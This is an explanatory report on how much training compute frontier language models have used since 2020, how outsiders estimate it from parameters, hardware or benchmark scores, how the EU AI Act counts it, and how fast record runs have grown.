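# Growth in the compute and optimisation applied to frontier AI models since 2020

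## What training compute and optimisation pressure mean

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is one of the main inputs to AI progress, along with the data a model learns from and the algorithms used to train it, and is the easiest of these to measure. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have increased training compute steeply since 2020.

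Optimisation pressure is a looser term. It refers to how strongly training selects for whatever the developer scores the model on, such as accurate prediction of text or correct answers to maths problems. Developers use compute to apply this pressure, but how much pressure a given amount of compute produces varies a good deal. Whether today's models have had a thousand times more optimisation than those of 2020 could therefore depend on whether "optimisation" means compute or optimisation pressure.

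### How a model learns

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a parameter or weight. Programmers don't set these strengths by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, the training algorithm adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes, and the model learns patterns from examples in the process.

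A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a collection of web pages in which about 16 billion words came to 23 billion tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of 1, and about 10.8 if it had learned nothing and gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability. At a loss of 3, the right token typically gets a probability of about 5%.

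Training lowers the loss through a very large number of small corrections, the gradient steps. In each step the computer does the following:

- it runs a batch of text through the network and works out the loss (the forward pass);
- it goes back through the layers and finds, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly (the backward pass, which yields the gradient);
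- it moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

In its simplest form, the rule is: new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient, where the learning rate sets the size of the step. The cycle then repeats with the next batch. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in mid-2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million. At that batch size, the run comes to roughly 94,000 steps, each of which adjusted all 175 billion parameters.

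In this phase, called pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular skill at following instructions. Developers then refine the base model, in part through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of predicting given text. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and gradient steps make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers use automatic checks for tasks that require factual correctness. RL changes the model through gradient steps, as pretraining does, and the same unit can measure the compute it uses.

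### FLOP, orders of magnitude and the GPT-3 baseline

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation and FLOP/s its speed, but many older papers write "flops" for both. Some also use petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

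Brown and colleagues count six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token for GPT-3. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work. Multiplying six by 174.6 billion parameters (usually rounded to 175 billion) and 300 billion tokens gives a total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to complete them.

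The baseline for every later comparison in this report is GPT-3's pretraining compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 is a sensible starting point because it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense language model, and because its developer published the inputs needed to calculate the figure. Brown and colleagues tested the model without further training on specific tasks, so the baseline includes no RL compute.

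Numbers of this size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be three OOM above GPT-3. Successive increases can be added in OOM, so a tenfold increase followed by a threefold one is 1 + 0.48 = 1.48 OOM, or a factor of 10 × 3 = 30.

Growth rates come in three forms, and any one of them gives the other two. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then:

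- OOM a year = log₁₀ g
- doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g, or about 3.61 ÷ (OOM a year)

For g = 5, the logarithm is 0.699, and 3.61 divided by 0.699 is 5.2. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives this rate for frontier language models since 2020 as 5x a year, 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. All three describe the same trend, although the doubling time may make it sound faster than the OOM figure does.

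| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 12 months |

Rounding errors in annual growth rates compound. A rate given as "0.7 OOM a year" could be anything between 0.65 and 0.75, or 4.5x to 5.6x a year. Over six years, total growth at the two ends of that range differs by a factor of four.

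### What more compute buys

Developers spend more on compute because the results are, within limits, predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how the loss falls as a model gets more parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss on text that they had kept out of training. The loss followed a power law in each of the three inputs, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. For compute, spent as well as possible, the law was

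L = (k / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and k is a constant. The exponent is small. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. The next factor of ten removes 11% of what is left. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million-fold, or six OOM. In plain words, every tenfold increase helps by a similar proportion and costs ten times as much as the one before.

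Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the law cannot hold without limit, because text is never perfectly predictable and the loss must level off above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the law as L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is a constant floor and only the loss above it shrinks as compute grows. It also treats the formula as a local empirical model, because the slope differs between experimental regimes. Extrapolating from the formula therefore assumes that the regime will not change.

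GPT-3, an early test of that bet, extended the compute trend by about two orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the predicted loss curve. The evidence that lower loss makes a model more useful was more mixed. On LAMBADA, a test where a model must supply the last word of a passage, other researchers had gained only 1.5% from doubling model size and concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 then scored 76% without being shown any examples, against a previous best of 68%. Yet it still struggled on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Compute predicts a model's loss much more reliably than its performance on any particular task.

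Even so, forecasters have good reason to track compute. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues call it the easiest factor behind progress to quantify and use it as a proxy for overall progress. They compiled training compute figures for 123 notable systems. By late 2026, the public database described on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page covered more than 3,700 models, though not all had a compute figure.

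Unlike test scores, the FLOP is also a stable unit, the same in 2026 as it was in 2020. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that test scores come in different units and that models surpass the tests. Models took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

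Training compute has become a somewhat weaker proxy for capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used. The report gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests.

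### Raw compute, effective compute and distance moved

Much of the confusion about how much more optimisation goes into a model comes from the use of one phrase for three quantities.

Raw compute is the number of operations used in training. An operation counts the same whether the developer's method is good or poor.

Effective compute corrects for this. Hernandez and Brown ask how much compute a developer would have needed to match a newer model's performance by scaling up an older one, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more formal version. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given performance and the new method needs only C/f, then f is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by f. The gain f can itself depend on C, so a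 multiplier that holds at one scale may fail at another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a hypothetical example in which an innovation reduces the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for an enormous one. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a simplification, which seems fair as long as the figures are treated as approximate.

Developers can improve a training method just by dividing the same compute differently between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same raw compute as the earlier Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead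 of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla significantly outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests, so its effective compute was higher, measured against Gopher's method. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the rule is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train a small model for much longer than the rule suggests, because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

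Distance moved is how far training changes the model's behaviour from a starting point. In RL, it is usually measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the model gives its outputs before and after training. Compute is a poor guide to this distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. A run that continues after the loss has nearly levelled out uses a lot of compute and changes very little.

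Suppose a developer trains model A with GPT-3's method and GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, then trains model B with the same number of operations but a method that needs a quarter of the compute to reach the same loss. Both models use the same raw compute, but model B's effective compute is four times as large, equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method. This is an increase of 0.6 orders of magnitude.

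Next the developer makes model C by giving B a short course of RL on maths problems, which takes a further 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. This raises raw compute by 1%, or 0.004 OOM, which is too small to see on a chart. But B used to answer a maths problem with a quick guess, and C writes out a page of working first, so the distance from B to C on such problems is large. The change in effective compute depends on how performance is measured. On loss over ordinary text, C is no better than B and may be slightly worse. But B's method might have needed many times the compute to solve the same share of maths problems as C, and by that measure the extra 1% would count as a large gain.

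## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Most published figures for training compute are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 30 times GPT-3's total. In mid-2025 the list had 33 entries, and Epoch AI cited a figure directly from the developer's announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2. Eight entries, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no figure. Epoch AI estimated the rest from the size of the model and its training data, the chips and how long they ran, the cost of the run, or the model's test scores, depending on what it could find out.

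### Counting operations from parameters and tokens

If the developer has published the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D), the calculation takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations, and the backward pass accounts for the other four. For each layer of the network, the backward pass calculates how the loss would change with each weight, in order to update the weight, and how the loss would change with each input, in order to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight.

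Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, counts this as two operations, because chip makers normally do. A source that counts it as one will report half the compute for the same run.

GPT-3's baseline figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP comes from this formula. Epoch AI estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, based on its parameter count and training data. Dividing that by 6 × 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B thus has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on 52 times as many tokens. Its training compute was therefore 120 times GPT-3's, an increase of 2.1 OOM, of which the extra data accounts for 1.7.

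The number of parameters alone can be a misleading guide to compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should calculate training compute under EU law, describe an anonymous language model with 1.7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's. Its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. In another anonymous example, a developer made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens. Each pass takes as much compute as the first, so D is about 10 trillion.

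The formula is an approximation. It counts the parameters in the embedding table, which converts each token into a set of numbers by lookup and so requires no arithmetic. It also omits part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text, and this part grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI calculated the training compute of the original 2017 transformer, the design behind current language models, layer by layer and got 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Putting all 213 million of that model's parameters into the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 38% too high. Leaving out the 62 million parameters in the embedding tables gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is within 3% of Epoch AI's figure. In a model the size of GPT-3, the embedding table holds a tiny share of the parameters, so including it has little effect on the estimate.

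For a mixture-of-experts model, P should be the number of parameters active for each token. Some layers of these models consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks only a few of them to process each token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens. The run takes 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Setting P to 400 billion would make the estimate ten times too high.

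### Counting chips and time

Developers of the largest models often keep parameters and tokens secret, but details of their hardware may come out through announcements, interviews or leaks. The estimate is then

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for video games and turned out to suit neural networks.

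Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI estimates it at around 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips. When a developer doesn't report the figure, Epoch AI uses one from comparable models of the same period.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. It can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. Developers don't always report which format they used. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, whose developers trained it for a week on a single V100, an older Nvidia GPU. They didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised arithmetic circuits, and these details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

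GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-known case. OpenAI has not published its training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data by the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to which OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. The European Commission's worked examples use a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for an A100 with 16-bit numbers. The calculation then goes as follows:

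- 25,000 chips × 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at peak;
- 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.2 million seconds;
- the product of the two is 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed;
- at an assumed utilisation of 35%, this leaves 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's compute. Changing the assumptions makes little difference. Ninety days at 30% utilisation would give 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 days at 50% would give 3.2 × 10²⁵. The larger risk is that the leaked figures are wrong, which checking the arithmetic would not reveal.

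Hardware estimates can also differ from operation counts when developers repeat calculations to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight, without any additional learning. A hardware estimate includes this extra work only if its utilisation figure covers all of the chip's operations rather than just the useful ones. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information for either method, because this avoids guessing at utilisation.

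When even the number of chips is unknown, compute can be estimated from the cost of the run. Epoch AI calculated the chip-hours for Mistral Large by dividing the known training cost by a cloud company's rental price for GPUs. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch AI converted to a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Inferring compute from test scores

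Some developers disclose neither a model's size nor its training hardware, but they do publish its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so Epoch AI estimates such a model's compute from its scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks available for that model.

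The curves are sigmoids, which are S-shaped: scores stay low at first, rise steeply, then level off towards the maximum. In its simplest form, with s for the score as a fraction of the maximum, the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₁₀ C − b)))

where b sets the compute at which models score 50% and a sets how steep the rise is. Solving for compute gives

log₁₀ C = b + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

On an invented benchmark with b = 24.5 and a = 1.5, a score of 80% corresponds to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a score of 82% to 3.2 × 10²⁵, about a fifth more. The same two-point difference matters much more near the top of the curve, where 95% corresponds to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 97% to 6.6 × 10²⁶. A few lucky answers could then more than double the estimate, so the benchmark is of little use for estimating compute once models get nearly everything right.

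Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute, one at a time, and estimating each from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the true figure of 3.0 × 10²⁴, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ against a true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴. An overestimate would be expected if DeepSeek's training method was more efficient than those of the models used to fit the curve, because the method counts gains from efficiency as extra compute. The test also relied on a small set of models whose developers had published their details, and it is hard to know whether models from secretive developers follow the same curves.

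Epoch AI tries to limit the efficiency problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. That works for models of roughly the same age. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models in the exercise, because better algorithms would have made its compute look larger than it was.

The method also fails for reasoning models such as o1, which write out long chains of working before they answer. This uses additional compute for every question, and part of their score comes from that compute rather than from training. A curve fitted to models that answer straight away would therefore overestimate their training compute. Most leading models now reason in this way, so the method is mainly useful for models released up to about the end of 2024.

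Compute estimates made from test scores are also unsuitable for studying how compute affects test scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI advises users of its database to filter them out for such work.

### How wide the error bands are

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, each standing for a 90% confidence interval. The intervals are multiplicative, so "±3x" means from a third of the estimate to three times it. The table shows the three intervals for an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

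| Label | Band | In OOM | Range around 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3x | ±0.5 | 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ | The developer reports the details, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | ±10x | ±1 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ | The number format is unknown as well |
| Speculative | ±31x | ±1.5 | 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶ | Training time and hardware are largely guesswork |

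Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate on its methods page, but labels the same figure "Low-precision" in its list of large models. The wider "Speculative" band looks too cautious for GPT-4's compute. Its lower end would mean that GPT-4 took only about twice as much compute as GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with the leaked hardware figures unless they are badly wrong. One possible explanation is that the label also covers parameters and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the recorded values.

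Even a threefold error in a compute estimate is tolerable when comparing models released several years apart. Llama 3.1 405B used 2.1 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3, so a threefold error would still leave a very large increase. The same error could easily reverse the ranking of two models released in the same year.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of a current model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, from the hardware used to train it. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no parameter count, token count or training time. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details or architecture. Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench,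 a test of hacking skill, but a sigmoid is almost flat at scores this high, so they don't help in estimating compute.

Brockman gave one number, telling Stratechery that Astra was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also attributes the figure to OpenAI, which said the run was its largest ever and took place at its Stargate site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a similar number, which The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports as more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in NVLink72 racks. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) correctly refers to GPUs in its headline but to 100,000 "server racks" in its text, which would contain 7.2 million GPUs at 72 per rack.

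The other inputs have to be assumed. OpenAI trains its frontier models on supercomputers, including one in Abilene, Texas, that use Nvidia's GB200. A reasonable peak speed for one of these GPUs is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 2,500 times GPT-3's compute.

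The table gives totals under different assumptions, all calculated from one disclosed number, the 100,000 GPUs. The rows for 8-bit numbers assume that the chip runs twice as fast as it does with 16-bit numbers.

| Assumed duration | Assumed number format | Assumed utilisation | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16-bit | 40% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 16-bit | 30% | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
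| 90 days | 16-bit | 40% | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 120 days | 16-bit | 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 90 days | 8-bit | 40% | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 120 days | 8-bit | 50% | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

The highest total is ten times the lowest, so the central estimate is within about a factor of three of the true total if these assumptions cover the true values. They may not, because "more than 100,000" sets no upper limit on the number of chips, and the full 100,000 may have worked together for only part of the run. The 8-bit rows are probably too high, because developers who train with 8-bit numbers tend to keep some operations in a more precise format.

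Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion, but gives no source for the duration. Renting 100,000 GPUs for 90 days at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost $540 million, and 120 days at $3.50 would cost just over $1 billion. The cost range therefore follows from the duration and the hourly prices that Infobae quotes, so it is not independent evidence for the duration.

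OpenAI described the run as its largest ever, which gives a rough lower bound on its compute. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from early 2025, is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the estimate for a 30-day run is four times that.

### What a total includes and leaves out

Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still report different totals for its training compute if they disagree about which computation counts as training.

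Experiments are usually the largest omission from these estimates. Before the final run, developers try out many smaller models and abandon some attempts. Epoch AI's training compute figures cover only the final run. Including experiments can change which of two models appears to have used more compute. Epoch AI thinks, for example, that GPT-5 would then probably overtake GPT-4.5.

It is also unclear how much later training counts towards a model's total. Epoch AI's database includes the compute of any pretrained model that forms a component of the new one, but it records fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in a separate column. An entry counts as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it is clearly a distinct phase that starts from a pretrained model. Read literally, the second criterion would cover much of today's reinforcement learning. GPT-3 had no reinforcement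 learning, so its figure is unaffected, but a comparison with a recent model can depend on which column is used.

Which compute counts as training compute has legal consequences in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations took effect, the European Commission published guidelines on what this means. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

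The European Commission generally expects developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This count is broader than Epoch AI's main figure in some respects and matches it in others.

| | Epoch AI's database | European Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | Separate column | Counted |
| Earlier models built into the new one | Counted | Counted |
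| Exploratory experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| 8-bit operations | Same as any other | Same as any other |
| Accuracy | 90% interval of ±3x, ±10x or ±31x | Within 30%, in the developer's best judgement |

The Commission excludes experiments whose only benefit is what researchers learn from them. It also excludes safety testing, the recalculation of discarded intermediate results, and the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

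Synthetic data is text that another model has written for training purposes. The formula 6 × P × D counts the compute used to train on this text but not the compute used to generate it. Under the guidelines, developers must add the generation compute unless the data are publicly accessible, and they must include text they discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. But when a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the teacher does not count.

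In a hypothetical example, a student model with 20 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A teacher model with 500 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total counted under these rules is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. It excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even if that was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer had kept only one in ten of the teacher's tokens to get the same training data, generation would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP and the student would be over the threshold.

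Epoch AI and the Commission count all operations equally, whatever the number format. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time, and the reported compute rises proportionally, although each operation is less precise. Accepting this distortion means that neither has to decide how much weight to give an 8-bit operation.

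A developer that knows its own token count should easily be able to estimate training compute within the Commission's 30% margin. Outsiders cannot estimate it that accurately. Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch AI found 22 that it believed were below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not confidently rule out.

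## How fast the largest training runs have grown since 2020

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, an earlier record-holder. Epoch AI also gives a figure of about 10,000-fold growth since 2020, based on a line fitted through the leading models. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so measuring from it makes growth look smaller.

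### The record runs

The dates and compute figures below come from Epoch AI's table of notable models, which ends in September 2025. The last two columns compare each model with GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Multiple of GPT-3 | OOM above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Developer published the inputs | 1 | 0 |
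| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Developer published the inputs | 8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision, from hardware and training time | 67 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision, from hardware and test scores | 160 | 2.2 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | High-precision, from hardware and company statements | 1,100 | 3.0 |
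| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Approximate outside estimate | 1,600 | 3.2 |

The "high-precision" label for Grok 3 comes from an older Epoch AI list, which gave the model's training compute as 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30% above the figure in the table. Epoch AI revised its estimate for GPT-4.5 by more, from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the older list to 2.1 × 10²⁶ in the newer table. Neither revision changes which model held the record.

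The table leaves out several short-lived records from 2021. The first model to pass GPT-3 was AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, more than 14 months later and with only a fifth more training compute. The order of the records after that is uncertain. Epoch AI lists Google's FLAN at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2021, which would make PaLM only a slight advance on it. But FLAN is a fine-tuned version of an early LaMDA model, and Epoch AI lists LaMDA at 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth as much.

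The record for training compute has risen in uneven jumps, growing at a rate of 9.5x a year between PaLM and GPT-4 and 2.5x a year between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Over the 5.1 years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, growth averaged 4.2x a year, or 0.63 orders of magnitude. If the estimate for Grok 4 is three times too high or too low, the average would be 3.4x or 5.2x respectively.

### How a trend is fitted

OpenAI popularised this kind of count in 2018 with a post called *AI and Compute*, which covered the largest training runs since 2012. The post reported that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5x a year. It found a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

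A fitted trend uses many more models than a comparison between two records, which depends entirely on the two models that set them. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in a study for Epoch AI, used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024.

Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out, so the compute needed to qualify rises over time. Anthropic's Claude 2, at 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was the third-largest model in Epoch AI's table when it was released in July 2023. A year later, Apple's AFM-server used slightly more compute but was well outside the top ten.

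Sevilla and Roldán then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

where C is training compute, t is the release date in years and b is growth in OOM a year. The fit chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared distances between the models and the line. On a logarithmic scale, a model at three times the line's value is as far from it as a model at a third.

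The error range comes from the bootstrap, a method that draws a new sample of the same size from the list of models, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 90% of the slopes forms the 90% confidence interval. The interval shows how much the result depends on which models are in the data. It doesn't cover errors that all the estimates share. For example, if outsiders increasingly underestimated the compute of secretive developers, all 1,000 slopes would be too low.

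A single line may also hide a change of pace. To test for one, Sevilla and Roldán added a bend at a date t₀:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The last term is zero before t₀, so the slope is b before that date and b + c after it. They also tried a version in which compute could jump at the break, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising.

A more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so they compared the options by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

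BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities, n is the number of models and L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better, and each additional quantity raises the score unless the fit improves enough to offset the increase. As a rule of thumb, a difference of more than ten is strong evidence and a difference of less than two means very little.

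### How much the rate depends on the choices

For all notable models, no alternative was clearly better than a single straight line. For frontier models, a line with a bend scored 21 points better than a straight one and beat it in every bootstrap sample. Sevilla and Roldán concluded that growth at the frontier slowed to 4.2x a year in about 2018, though the change could have come at any time from late 2016 to mid-2019.

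The table gives their main results, together with the more recent rate and interval for language models from Epoch AI's overview of its research.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Top 10, after the slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
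| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models, after their slowdown | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Frontier language models, later estimate | since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x |

The 4.2x rate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two of DeepMind's Go programs. Sevilla and Roldán left them out because most of the programs' compute was used to simulate games for training data, and because two large outliers in 2017 steepen the trend before then and flatten it afterwards. With both programs included, the line with a bend gives only 3.3x a year after 2018. The line with a jump fits the same data better by six points and gives 4.4x, so the low figure depends on how the break is modelled as well as on the outliers.

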